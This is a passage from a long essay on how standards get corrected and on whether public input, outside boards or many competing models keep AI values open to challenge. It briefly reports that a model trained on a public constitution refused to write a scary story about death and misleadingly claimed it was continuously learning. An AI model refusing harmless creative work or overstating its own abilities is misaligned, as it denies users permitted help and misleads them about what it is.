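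Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the old formula, arguing that it led to the same treatment for Black and other patients whose measured kidney function was the same. He cites a projection that the new formula will remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults. Some of them may miss treatment they need. Any formula based on creatinine makes errors, and the choice of formula partly determines which patients those errors harm.

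### Unicode's promise never to remove anything

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every letter, symbol and emoji, so that one device can display text from another. The Unicode Consortium maintains it, a non-profit whose voting members are mainly large technology companies. Anyone can propose a new character. In 2016 Rayouf Alhumedhi, a 15-year-old Saudi living in Berlin, proposed an emoji of a woman in a headscarf, and the Consortium added one the following year.

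Since version 2.0 of Unicode, published in 1996, the Unicode Consortium has promised never to move or delete a character. It had just moved thousands of Korean characters to new numbers, so software that followed the new version displayed older Korean text as nonsense. The Consortium won't change a character's official name either. One bracket has had "BRAKCET" in its name since 2005, and the Consortium can only publish the correct spelling alongside it.

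The policy that preserves harmless misspellings also preserves decisions that people care about. Chinese, Japanese and Korean share many characters whose forms differ slightly between the languages. Unicode's designers usually gave each shared character a single number, and some Japanese critics objected that this treated a national style of writing as a matter of font. The Consortium can't reverse that decision without damaging a vast number of existing documents, so it has added codes that let a writer specify which form to display.

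Companies can also change what a character conveys while its number in the standard stays the same. In 2016 Apple began showing the pistol emoji as a green water pistol, and by 2018 most other large companies had done the same. X, formerly Twitter, went back to a realistic gun in 2024. A message written as a joke could therefore look like a threat, or the other way round.

Even when anyone can propose changes to a standard, some participants have more influence than others. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private international bodies that write product and accounting standards. They found that firms prevailed when their national organisations passed on information early and presented a single position. European firms often did better than American ones in setting product standards because Europe's national bodies were better coordinated. American firms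 had the advantage in accounting because one body dominated American standard-setting, while Europe's was fragmented. Technical knowledge and money mattered too, but firms that learned of a proposal late often found that others had already settled its main points.

### Should Germany write its law down?

In 1814 the German states had no common civil law. Depending on where they lived, people followed Roman law, local custom, a Prussian or Austrian code, or the code Napoleon had brought to the Rhineland. Anton Friedrich Justus Thibaut, a law professor in Heidelberg, published a pamphlet calling for a single code for all of Germany that would be clear enough for citizens to understand.

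Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a professor in Berlin, replied the same year. He argued that law grows out of a people's shared life, much as language does, and that a legislator can't simply invent it. He also thought the lawyers of his day weren't skilled enough to write a good code. A code would give their mistakes official force and spread them everywhere, and later lawyers would study the text instead of the life it was supposed to serve.

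In England, Jeremy Bentham had already argued the opposite. English judges developed much of the law through their decisions, so people might learn that something was forbidden only after they had done it. Bentham compared this to training a dog by waiting until it misbehaves and then beating it. If legislators wrote the law down, people could know it in advance and criticise it. He also wanted legislators to publish their reasons next to each rule, so that readers could judge them.

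Savigny's side won for most of the century. Germany became a single state in 1871, adopted a civil code in 1896 and put it into force in 1900. Section 1354 of the code is a good test of Bentham's hopes. It gave the husband the right to decide all matters of married life, including where the couple lived. The rule was clear, and women's associations protested against the draft before parliament passed it, but they lost. German women couldn't vote until 1918.

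The constitution of 1949 guaranteed equal rights and gave parliament until 31 March 1953 to change any laws that conflicted with them. Parliament missed the deadline. The law that repealed the husband's right took effect on 1 July 1958, 62 years after the code was adopted, even though the rule had been clearly stated all that time.

Unwritten rules can last just as long, so this doesn't prove Savigny right. Under England's uncodified common law, a husband was largely immune from prosecution for raping his wife until 1991. The German code also fixed the law less firmly than Savigny feared, because judges could change how they applied it without changing its text. After the hyperinflation of 1923, the highest civil court used the code's general requirement of good faith to stop debtors from paying off mortgages in worthless money. Under the Nazis, judges used similarly broad clauses to bring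 the regime's ideology into private law while most of the wording stayed the same, as the legal historian Bernd Rüthers documented in 1968.

### What made change possible

The table compares the cases on the same points.

| Standard | Was the value in the text? | Who could amend it? | Were challengers organised? | What did switching require? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | No text, and little dispute about values | Nobody for everyone at once | Barely | Weeks of practice for each typist | Still standard |
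| Diagnosis of homosexuality | The label was, but not the reason for it | The association's trustees, subject to a members' vote | Yes, inside and outside the profession | A new page, then changes in practice | Removed in 1973, with a remnant until 1987 |
| Race in the kidney formula | The adjustment was, but not the judgment behind it | No single body for laboratories; OPTN for transplants | Yes, among students and doctors | New software and a review of waiting lists | Dropped from 2021, unevenly |
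| Unicode characters | The rule against removal is | The Consortium, which has bound itself | Often, for new characters | Deletion would damage old documents | Frequent additions, no removals |
| Husband's authority in German law | Yes, in plain words | Parliament | Yes, but women had no vote until 1918 | A new statute | Repealed from 1958 |

Writing a value down helped its challengers less than Bentham might have expected. The rule on husbands was the clearest of these texts and took the longest to repeal. Writing probably helped more when it forced someone to give a reason, as Spitzer did, because others could apply that reason to cases its author had wanted to leave alone.

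Standards changed faster when their owner had authority over all the users. OPTN's ban reached every transplant programme within weeks, while about a third of the surveyed laboratories hadn't adopted the main new formula some two years after the task force recommended it. But an owner can also refuse to act, as the German parliament did for decades, or promise never to act, as the Unicode Consortium did. So it mattered whether challengers could make the owner respond. The activists of 1970 had no formal way to do this, so they resorted to disruption. The psychiatrists who opposed them used their formal right to a referendum but lost the vote.

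The difficulty of switching seems to explain why Unicode and perhaps the keyboard have lasted, but not why German husbands kept their authority, which a single statute could have ended at any time. Arthur's mechanism is therefore only one way for a standard to last. The husbands kept their authority because the people who benefited from it also controlled the means of changing it.

### Corrections that people remember

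Five cases can't show how often standards get corrected, especially as four of them are famous because somebody challenged them. The homosexuality diagnosis has histories, anniversaries and surviving campaigners. Historians can find much less evidence of a harmful category that nobody organised against.

The corrected page of the manual shows how narrow a success can be, because the association corrected only the item that people had protested about. The broader heading of "sexual deviations" still covered people attracted to anything other than the opposite sex. In a footnote, the association admitted that this was inconsistent with its new thinking, but said the heading would stay for the time being because nobody had made specific recommendations for changing it. "Transvestitism" and fetishism also remained on the list below the heading.

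Writers on path dependence have the opposite bias, since they look for standards that people got stuck with. Liebowitz and Margolis suspected that economists kept repeating the QWERTY story because they had few other good examples. An unbiased estimate would need to start from a complete list, such as every diagnosis in the 1968 manual, and trace what happened to each one. It would also need to separate the diagnoses that survived because they were sound from those that survived because their critics weren't heard.

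### How a model differs from a standard

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways in which products come to work together: users each choose for themselves, a committee negotiates, everyone follows a leader, or people use converters. A popular AI model spreads mostly by individual choice. But the daughter with the dying father gains little from other families using the same model. She can put her question to a second model within a minute, whereas a typist needed a keyboard that matched other people's machines. Arthur's mechanism is therefore probably weak for personal advice.

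Lock-in may be stronger for institutions. A hospital that has built its records system around one model has to test and adapt everything again if it switches. Wide use also brings a developer money and data to improve its model, much as the technologies Arthur describes improve with adoption. If a hospital's staff stop noticing which model drafts their letters to families, Bowker and Star's point about unnoticed standards will also apply.

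Changing the wording of a standard also has more predictable effects than changing an AI model's constitution. Once a laboratory removes the race adjustment from its software, every later estimate will leave it out. A developer that rewrites its model's constitution still has to train the model and check whether the correction worked. The German code is the closest parallel among these cases, because its effect depended on how judges interpreted phrases such as "good faith". But German judges published their reasoning, and lawyers could challenge it on appeal.

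Standards usually stay the same until someone amends them, so challengers know what they are trying to change and can keep the changes they win. The husband's authority, for example, did not return in 1960. AI developers, however, replace their models every few months, often for reasons unrelated to values. A new model can accidentally remove a bad default or a good one that people fought for.

A developer can apply a change to every copy of a model it runs, whereas the transplant network had to wait for hundreds of programmes to act. But people have fewer formal ways to hold a developer to account. OPTN asked for public comment before it banned race-based estimates, and 200 psychiatrists could make their association's trustees defend a decision before the whole membership. Users who dislike a change to ChatGPT or Claude can complain or leave, but they can't force the company to hold a vote,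 however many of them sign a petition.

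## Does public input give people a real say over a model?

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to train an experimental model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on. OpenAI has since paid outside teams to develop ways of consulting the public, and has surveyed people in 19 countries. These exercises are the best evidence for the fourth premise of the argument for openness, that the people a model affects have a say in what gets corrected.

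### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region, but it couldn't balance the sample by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor answers.

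Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass on rules such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add rules of their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 rules, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

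The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that this kind of training couldn't carry out, such as one telling the AI to report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. They ranked these by a measure of agreement and kept the highest-ranked until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They then merged overlapping statements and turned each into an instruction for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.

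About half of the ideas in the public version also appeared in Anthropic's text. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities, and it focused more on what a model should do than on what it should avoid. It had nothing close to Anthropic's principle against giving an impression of medical authority, so a model trained on it would have had one less reason to send the daughter back to her father's doctors.

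Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and the other written by Anthropic. Using the public's principles did little to worsen the model. The two performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. People who compared the models found no significant difference in helpfulness. They rated Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, but the difference was barely significant.

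The public's principles did change the model's behaviour. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model set out the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to give a view. Some principles had effects that their supporters may not have wanted. One favoured the "least scary" response, and the public model refused to write a scary story about death. Another favoured responses that showed learning from mistakes, and the public model, when asked whether it could learn new things, misleadingly replied that it was learning continuously and getting smarter. Participants had no chance to notice such problems because they voted on general rules without seeing any replies.

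The researchers told participants that the rules would be used "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". This was true of the experimental model, but the effect on the Claude that people use was much smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used in training, and Anthropic chose which principle to add.

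### When a majority and a minority want different rules

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a kind of majority rule. In fact, the researchers chose a stricter test so that a large group could not simply outvote a smaller one. Polis sorted participants by their voting patterns into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement, the researchers then calculated:

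score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A score of 1 means everyone in both groups agrees, and a score of 0 means nobody in at least one group does. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on two rules for advising the families of dying patients, and only one can be adopted. Group A has 700 members, and group B, which is more religious, has 300.

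| Rule | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the patient's comfort first | 98% | 60% | 86.6% | 0.59 |
| Ask what the patient believed before advising | 79% | 92% | 82.9% | 0.73 |

The model puts comfort first if the rule with the most votes wins, but asks about the patient's beliefs if the rule with the higher score wins. The comfort rule would miss the researchers' cut-off even though 866 of the 1,000 people supported it. Group A could fairly complain about that, but Group B could answer that both groups have to live with the same model, so a rule that two in five of Group B's members don't support is a poor default for it.

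The score protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose 50 devout people reject a rule that everyone else accepts, and the software puts 35 of them in group A and 15 in group B, so that support is 95% in each group. The rule then scores 0.90 and passes easily, and the 50 people get no more protection than a simple majority vote would give them. The score also depends on the number of groups. A rule with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four, which is below the cut-off. The researchers used Polis's usual method to form the groups and set the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's text. Other reasonable choices would have produced a different constitution from the same votes.

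The rule also left gaps where people disagreed. In the real exercise, one statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the two groups, so the constitution includes neither. A model trained on it still has to answer questions in which the two conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. Their 75 principles favour respecting human autonomy, avoiding harm and encouraging acceptance of people of all religions, but don't specify which should prevail when a family is deciding about a ventilator.

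### OpenAI's grants and its survey

OpenAI launched a grants programme called "Democratic inputs to AI" in May 2023 and gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of letting the public decide how AI should behave. The grants gave nobody authority over ChatGPT, and OpenAI said at the outset that it didn't intend the experiments to be binding, at least at first. OODA Loop reports that the programme led to a Collective Alignment team, which would build a system for collecting public input and try out the grantees' prototypes. In February 2025 OpenAI said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had led to some changes to the Model Spec.

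OpenAI's largest published exercise came six months later. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on contested subjects. They ranked four possible replies to each, gave their reasons, scored a list of criteria for a good reply and could add their own.

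OpenAI had a model write three of the four replies to represent different opinions. That was a sensible precaution, because people who want a different view can't show it by ranking replies that are all similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study of 15,000 people in five countries, found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading models.

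GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the document. OpenAI points out that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation. Its rankings may therefore have matched participants' preferences even where the wording allowed another answer, so the figure may overstate how well the document itself reflects their views.

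OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read participants' preferences and drafted changes, and a model checked these against the reasons participants had given. The researcher picked up subtler points. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the reply to address an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

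OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to do with the proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the main outcomes. The company adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed a decision until it had done more research and product work.

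The change OpenAI adopted cleared up an ambiguity in its existing policy. LLMBase reports two cases where participants wanted something the company restricted, and OpenAI kept the restrictions in both. OpenAI had also explained that a proposal to change a rule was less likely to succeed the higher the rule stood in the chain of command. The public therefore had more influence over details than over the hard rules.

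OpenAI's reasons were good. Someone who ranks a single reply sees one political message and can't judge what would happen if a campaign sent a million different ones. Participants who approved of erotica hadn't been asked to weigh it against children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence. An independent forum might well have reached the same decisions, but it would have put these reasons to the participants and listened to their answers first. OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with them, which it lists among the survey's limitations. It also concedes that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy.

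### Criteria that disappear in the summary

In January 2026 OpenAI published the criteria that participants had scored or written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the data, which cover 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another. The core version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request, chosen mainly by their average ratings.

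One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list included one criterion that the reply should give relevant Islamic context and another that it should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core list omits both but includes a criterion that the reply should mention how polygyny affects gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core lists often reflect the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

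Both versions were tested on pairs of new replies to the same request. The full version's scores put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking, and the core version's scores put 76% in the same order, so discarding most of the criteria doesn't seem to have reduced agreement with the average. But if a few participants cared a great deal about Islamic context and the core version served them worse, the average would hardly change, so this test can't show whether a summary has treated a minority badly.

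Publishing the full version lets outsiders look for what was lost in the core version. A researcher could find every criterion about religion and count how many remain in the core version. That gives critics better grounds to object than a survey result alone would, even though the participants had no way to reopen the question.

### What people ask for without a list

People may also agree with a rule when they read it but not think it matters much. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, who described in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request (49%), followed by friendliness and support (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from danger (21%).

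Some requests conflicted. Of the 15% of people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest were undecided. Of the 11% of answers that mentioned restrictions on what the AI may say, 23% opposed them, often as censorship. People also agreed on truthfulness but differed on what it meant. Some wanted the consensus of experts, others wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted views that experts might consider politically incorrect. A model that cited only medical guidelines to the daughter could satisfy the first group and annoy the others.

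This result is compatible with the 2023 experiment, in which the typical statement divided people very little, because the researchers asked different things. Huang and colleagues showed people rules and asked whether they agreed, and hardly anyone objects to an AI being honest, kind or fair. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents had to decide what to mention, so their answers are better evidence of their priorities. The daughter's question is about priorities, since everyone in her family may favour both comfort and respect for her father's beliefs and still disagree about the ventilator.

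People answered with what came to mind first, so the low percentages don't mean that most people reject these values. Their answers averaged 40 words, and they typically finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. Classifying the answers also took judgment. Two people who independently labelled a tenth of them reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Different coders could therefore produce different figures, though truthfulness leads by a wide margin.

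Only five of the 1,500 people asked for anything the researchers classed as devoutness. If a developer chose its principles by how often people mentioned them, it would leave out the father's faith. Many of the other 1,495 might have supported a rule about respecting a dying man's religion if somebody had suggested it and explained why it mattered. Participants in the 2023 experiment could suggest statements and vote on one another's, but they couldn't discuss them. In OpenAI's survey, nobody saw the criteria other participants wrote, so a devout person's argument could not have persuaded anyone.

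Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that people often attached conditions to their requests, such as wanting the AI to sound human only if the user asked. A specification with adjustable defaults can accommodate many of these conditions. But people can't express them just by choosing between two replies, so developers have good reason to collect explanations as well as rankings, as OpenAI did.

### Invited experts and internal reviewers

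Expert consultation reaches fewer people than a survey but gives each of them much more time. In August 2026, Anthropic invited a small group to a two-day session on rewriting Claude's constitution. The economist Tyler Cowen took part and described the session in *My recent visit to Anthropic*, published on Marginal Revolution. By his account, the group had serious time with key decision-makers, which no survey participant has had.

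Cowen told Anthropic that the constitution should borrow more from case law, in which judges work out general rules by deciding particular disputes. He suggested that a panel of different AIs could check whether Claude was following the document and alert a board of human adjudicators if it wasn't. The board would work like an independent judiciary and have authority over changes and remedies. He didn't report that Anthropic had agreed to any of this.

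Experts in such a session can improve a document a great deal by finding contradictions, supplying counterexamples and asking why a passage says what it does. But Anthropic chose the guests, and they represented only themselves. A scholar of religion might have raised the concerns of devout families very well, though those families could not have replaced a scholar who didn't.

At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI said in March that it had made many changes since 2024 in response to feedback forms, published criticism and its efforts to gather democratic input. But according to Newsroom America, when OpenAI reorganised the document in October, it said that it writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries.

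### Advice without authority

Critics object that a company keeps final control over its model however many people it consults. In Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), a professor of political economy wrote that Claude's constitution isn't really a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and "can rewrite it tomorrow". He compared the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose successors had no obligation to share his belief in religious tolerance or his opposition to torture. Anthropic's values might likewise change after a stock-market listing, a takeover or a change of leadership.

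He contrasts this with England after 1688. Earlier kings had often broken the terms of their loans. Once major changes to taxes and loans needed Parliament's consent, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king, it was in the king's interest to keep his promises. On this view, a promise becomes reliable when whoever made it would lose a lot by breaking it, and a company loses almost nothing by ignoring the result of a survey.

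In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) also note in passing that AI constitutions don't come from a democratic process, and that no independent body settles disputes about what they mean. The lack of an independent body may matter more in daily use. If the devout families argued that the model's advice breached a principle Anthropic or OpenAI had already published, the company that trained the model would decide whether they were right.

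OpenAI's published arguments provide much of the reply to this objection. The company has changed the Model Spec in response to criticism, any change to published rules has to be explicit, and it has released its survey data so others can check its conclusions. It also has to consider dangers that someone ranking sample replies won't see. Free Systems quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies, which concedes a good part of the objection.

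The companies could add that the participants in these exercises had no right to set rules for everyone else. If OpenAI had bound itself to its survey, about 1,000 recruits who read English would have made rules for more than a billion users. That would be hard to justify to families in Lagos or Jakarta. This is a strong argument against making surveys binding, but it doesn't justify letting the company judge complaints against itself. An independent body could hear those complaints without a public vote on each one, as courts do.

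Free Systems proposes an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to Anthropic's safety evaluations, release decisions and internal discussions. The board could delay a model's release by 90 days, by its own vote or in response to a petition from employees. Because a company that restrains itself might fall behind, the essay suggests that Anthropic could promise to accept the board if its rivals accepted similar ones. But the board's only task would be to prevent AI from enabling a dictatorship, so it would not help someone who thinks a model gives bad advice about dying.

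The same essay cites a more useful precedent, Meta's Oversight Board, which Facebook and Instagram users can ask to review decisions about their posts. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations on general policy. An equivalent for AI advice would need binding power over general policy instead, because a ruling on the daughter's own conversation would probably come too late for her father and wouldn't change the default.

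In the United States, a legislature would have difficulty giving the public authority over a model by dictating the text of its constitution. McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment protects the parts of an AI constitution that express a company's distinctive values. A law requiring a model's constitution to oppose "wokeness", for instance, would probably fail in court. They think the government could still require companies to publish these documents, refuse to buy models that don't meet its specifications, and regulate conduct. Courts haven't settled the question. A law requiring companies to hear complaints and give reasons might stand a better chance, because it would concern procedure more than opinion.

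### Who can start a complaint

The table compares the exercises by the four parts of contestability. The survey row includes the data that Hitzig and colleagues released.

| Exercise | Grounds to object | Way to object | Hearing | Power to bring about change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Partial: people saw proposed rules but no replies | Good, for 1,002 people | Weak: votes without discussion | Strong over an experimental model, slight over Claude |
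| OpenAI's grants, from 2023 | Varied between projects | Only for people in the funded trials | Varied between projects | None guaranteed |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Good: people saw replies, and outsiders can study the data | Good, for about 1,000 people | Weak: staff reviewed the results without the participants | Some, where OpenAI agreed |
| Anthropic's session, August 2026 | Good: experts discussed the document itself | Good, for a small invited group | Good, but the company was also the judge | Advice only |

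The exercises do best at letting selected people speak and worst at obliging the company to act. Anthropic's session came closest to a hearing but included the fewest people. Public input has clearly affected some rules, so the fourth premise has some support. But in none of these cases did the public get a company to change a model's values against the company's own judgment.

In all four, the organisers also chose the time, the participants and most of the questions. People usually realise they object to a rule only after it has affected them, and by then the survey or meeting where they could have objected may be over. The daughter can't require another survey or attend a meeting at Anthropic uninvited.

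## Would many models or many constitutions keep values more open?

If a company ignores the daughter's complaint, she can switch to a rival's app. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with a firm, a school or a government can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Surveys, petitions and protests are forms of voice, and a market with several models also allows exit.

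Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways performed badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would otherwise have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The railways could survive without them because public money covered the losses.

The same could happen with AI advice. Suppose 50,000 of the million families dislike how the model treats religion, and a rival's model suits them better. If they switch, they get better advice the same day without persuading anyone. But the first model keeps its default, and the devout families who remain have lost their allies. Some of them may not know about the rival, and others may use a hospital that chose the model for them. The developer will notice losing 5% of its users but may never learn why.

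The possibility of exit can also make complaints more effective. The customers who got GPT-4o restored in August 2025, for example, could have cancelled their subscriptions. But exit can also weaken a protest. Some supporters of the later campaign protested that GPT-4o had no equivalent replacement. If a rival had sold a close copy, many of them would probably have bought it and stopped protesting.

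### The case for many constitutions

*A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that each leading AI company should create many kinds of AI, based on many constitutions that reflect different values. Its four reasons are that diversification reduces risk, increases political legitimacy, creates value that emerges from variety, and avoids value lock-in.

The risk argument for many constitutions resembles the case for a diversified investment portfolio. In his Yale talk, Carlsmith says he doesn't want all AIs to have the same values or personality, even good ones, because different AIs can fail separately and offer different perspectives. Suppose every constitution has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake about dying patients. If a million families use models with the same constitution, there is a 5% chance that they all get bad advice. If they are spread evenly over twenty constitutions with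 unrelated mistakes, the expected number who get bad advice is still 50,000, but they almost certainly won't all get it. The chance that at least one constitution contains such a mistake rises to 64%.

That trade is good for advice, because the unaffected families give everyone something to compare the bad advice with, but poor if a single faulty AI could do irreparable harm. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a more basic objection. Making many different AIs might help if developers knew how to make even one in ten of them good, but the book argues that they don't.

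The legitimacy argument is that people who disagree about values shouldn't all have to live with one company's ranking of those values. R Street's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* similarly suggests that general-purpose AIs should learn from trainers and users and develop different moral temperaments, within firm legal rules against acts such as murder.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that some values make societies fail. It argues that developers should hold every AI to minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow variety only above them. In the ventilator case, a religious model and a secular one could give the same survival figures and still weigh them differently. But people might need to challenge these shared standards too. For example, a lawful model in Germany in 1930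 would have told a wife that her husband decided where they lived.

Variety among models plausibly helps when they approach a problem differently, because one model's answer may include something another's leaves out. People who see two different answers also learn that the question has more than one possible answer. These benefits disappear if models with different constitutions give the same answers.

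*Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that if one organisation controlled the development of AGI, it could permanently embed values that much of the world opposes. Many constitutions would make this less likely, but each could still become fixed. Similarly, ten models can each pass the feedback threshold if users trust them enough. The main benefit of having many constitutions is that people could compare the fixed values and move between them.

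Shomik Jain and colleagues proposed a different test in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2024). They draw on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow point people must get through to reach a wide range of opportunities. They say pluralism exists when no set of algorithms severely limits anyone's access to opportunity. By this test, the number of algorithms matters less than whether people have a way around them. Twenty hospitals using twenty different models would still form a bottleneck if all the models rejected the same patients, while one model with independent human review might not. The test suits hospital admissions and hiring better than advice, which rarely shuts anyone out directly.

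### Who would write and police them?

Carlsmith likes the idea that people could "vote with their feet" by choosing between companies with different constitutions, but he worries that only three or four companies can afford to build leading models. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* avoids this problem by asking each company to offer many AIs. The devout families could then change constitutions without changing companies. Customers would have more choice, but the company would still decide which constitutions to offer, train all the models and judge any complaints.

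Other proposals give outsiders a role. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes a process for developing and repeatedly revising constitutions for "sovereign" models, drawing on participatory design and citizen science. It leaves open who should write the first version and what would make that version legitimate. Tech Policy Press' *earning a social license for transformative ai* suggests a council that includes 100 representative members of the public, who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three constitutions from a pool supplied partly by the leading AI companies, but would not draft any. Choosing is easier than drafting, but the chosen constitutions would still have any gap shared by the whole pool, such as neglect of religion.

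Somebody would also have to check that each model follows its constitution. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 test conversations for OpenAI's Model Spec, so twenty documents of similar length would need about 12,000. Models could write and grade most of these, but journalists and regulators would still have to decide which results deserved attention. They would probably focus on the most popular constitutions, so one that suited a small religious group might get little outside scrutiny.

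### The same mistakes from different companies

The case for many models assumes that they differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on the right answers. On one benchmark, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second benchmark, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

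Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. In one case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. If the pattern for accurate models still holds, the best models of 2026 make fewer mistakes than those in the study, but a larger proportion of their mistakes are shared.

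Random choice is a low standard for comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who had never met would also tend to pick the same ones. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on each of six others. Flaws in the test also caused some of this agreement.

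Despite these reservations, agreement between two companies' models is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent experts. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated.

### Similar answers to open questions

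Unlike a multiple-choice question, the daughter's question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used software that converts texts into lists of numbers to score how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver.

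Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these scores are harder to interpret than they look. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and often a format, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, which was supposed to indicate convergence.

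Some excess similarity remained, since the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The river also appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. People might choose the river too, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study established whether they would be more original. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them.

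*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) did compare models with humans. The 301 Americans and 16 models had to name, for example, a city, a colour or a flower. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others were told they would get a reward only if their answer differed from that of another randomly chosen participant of the same kind. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

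| Pair | No reward for differing | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 9% |

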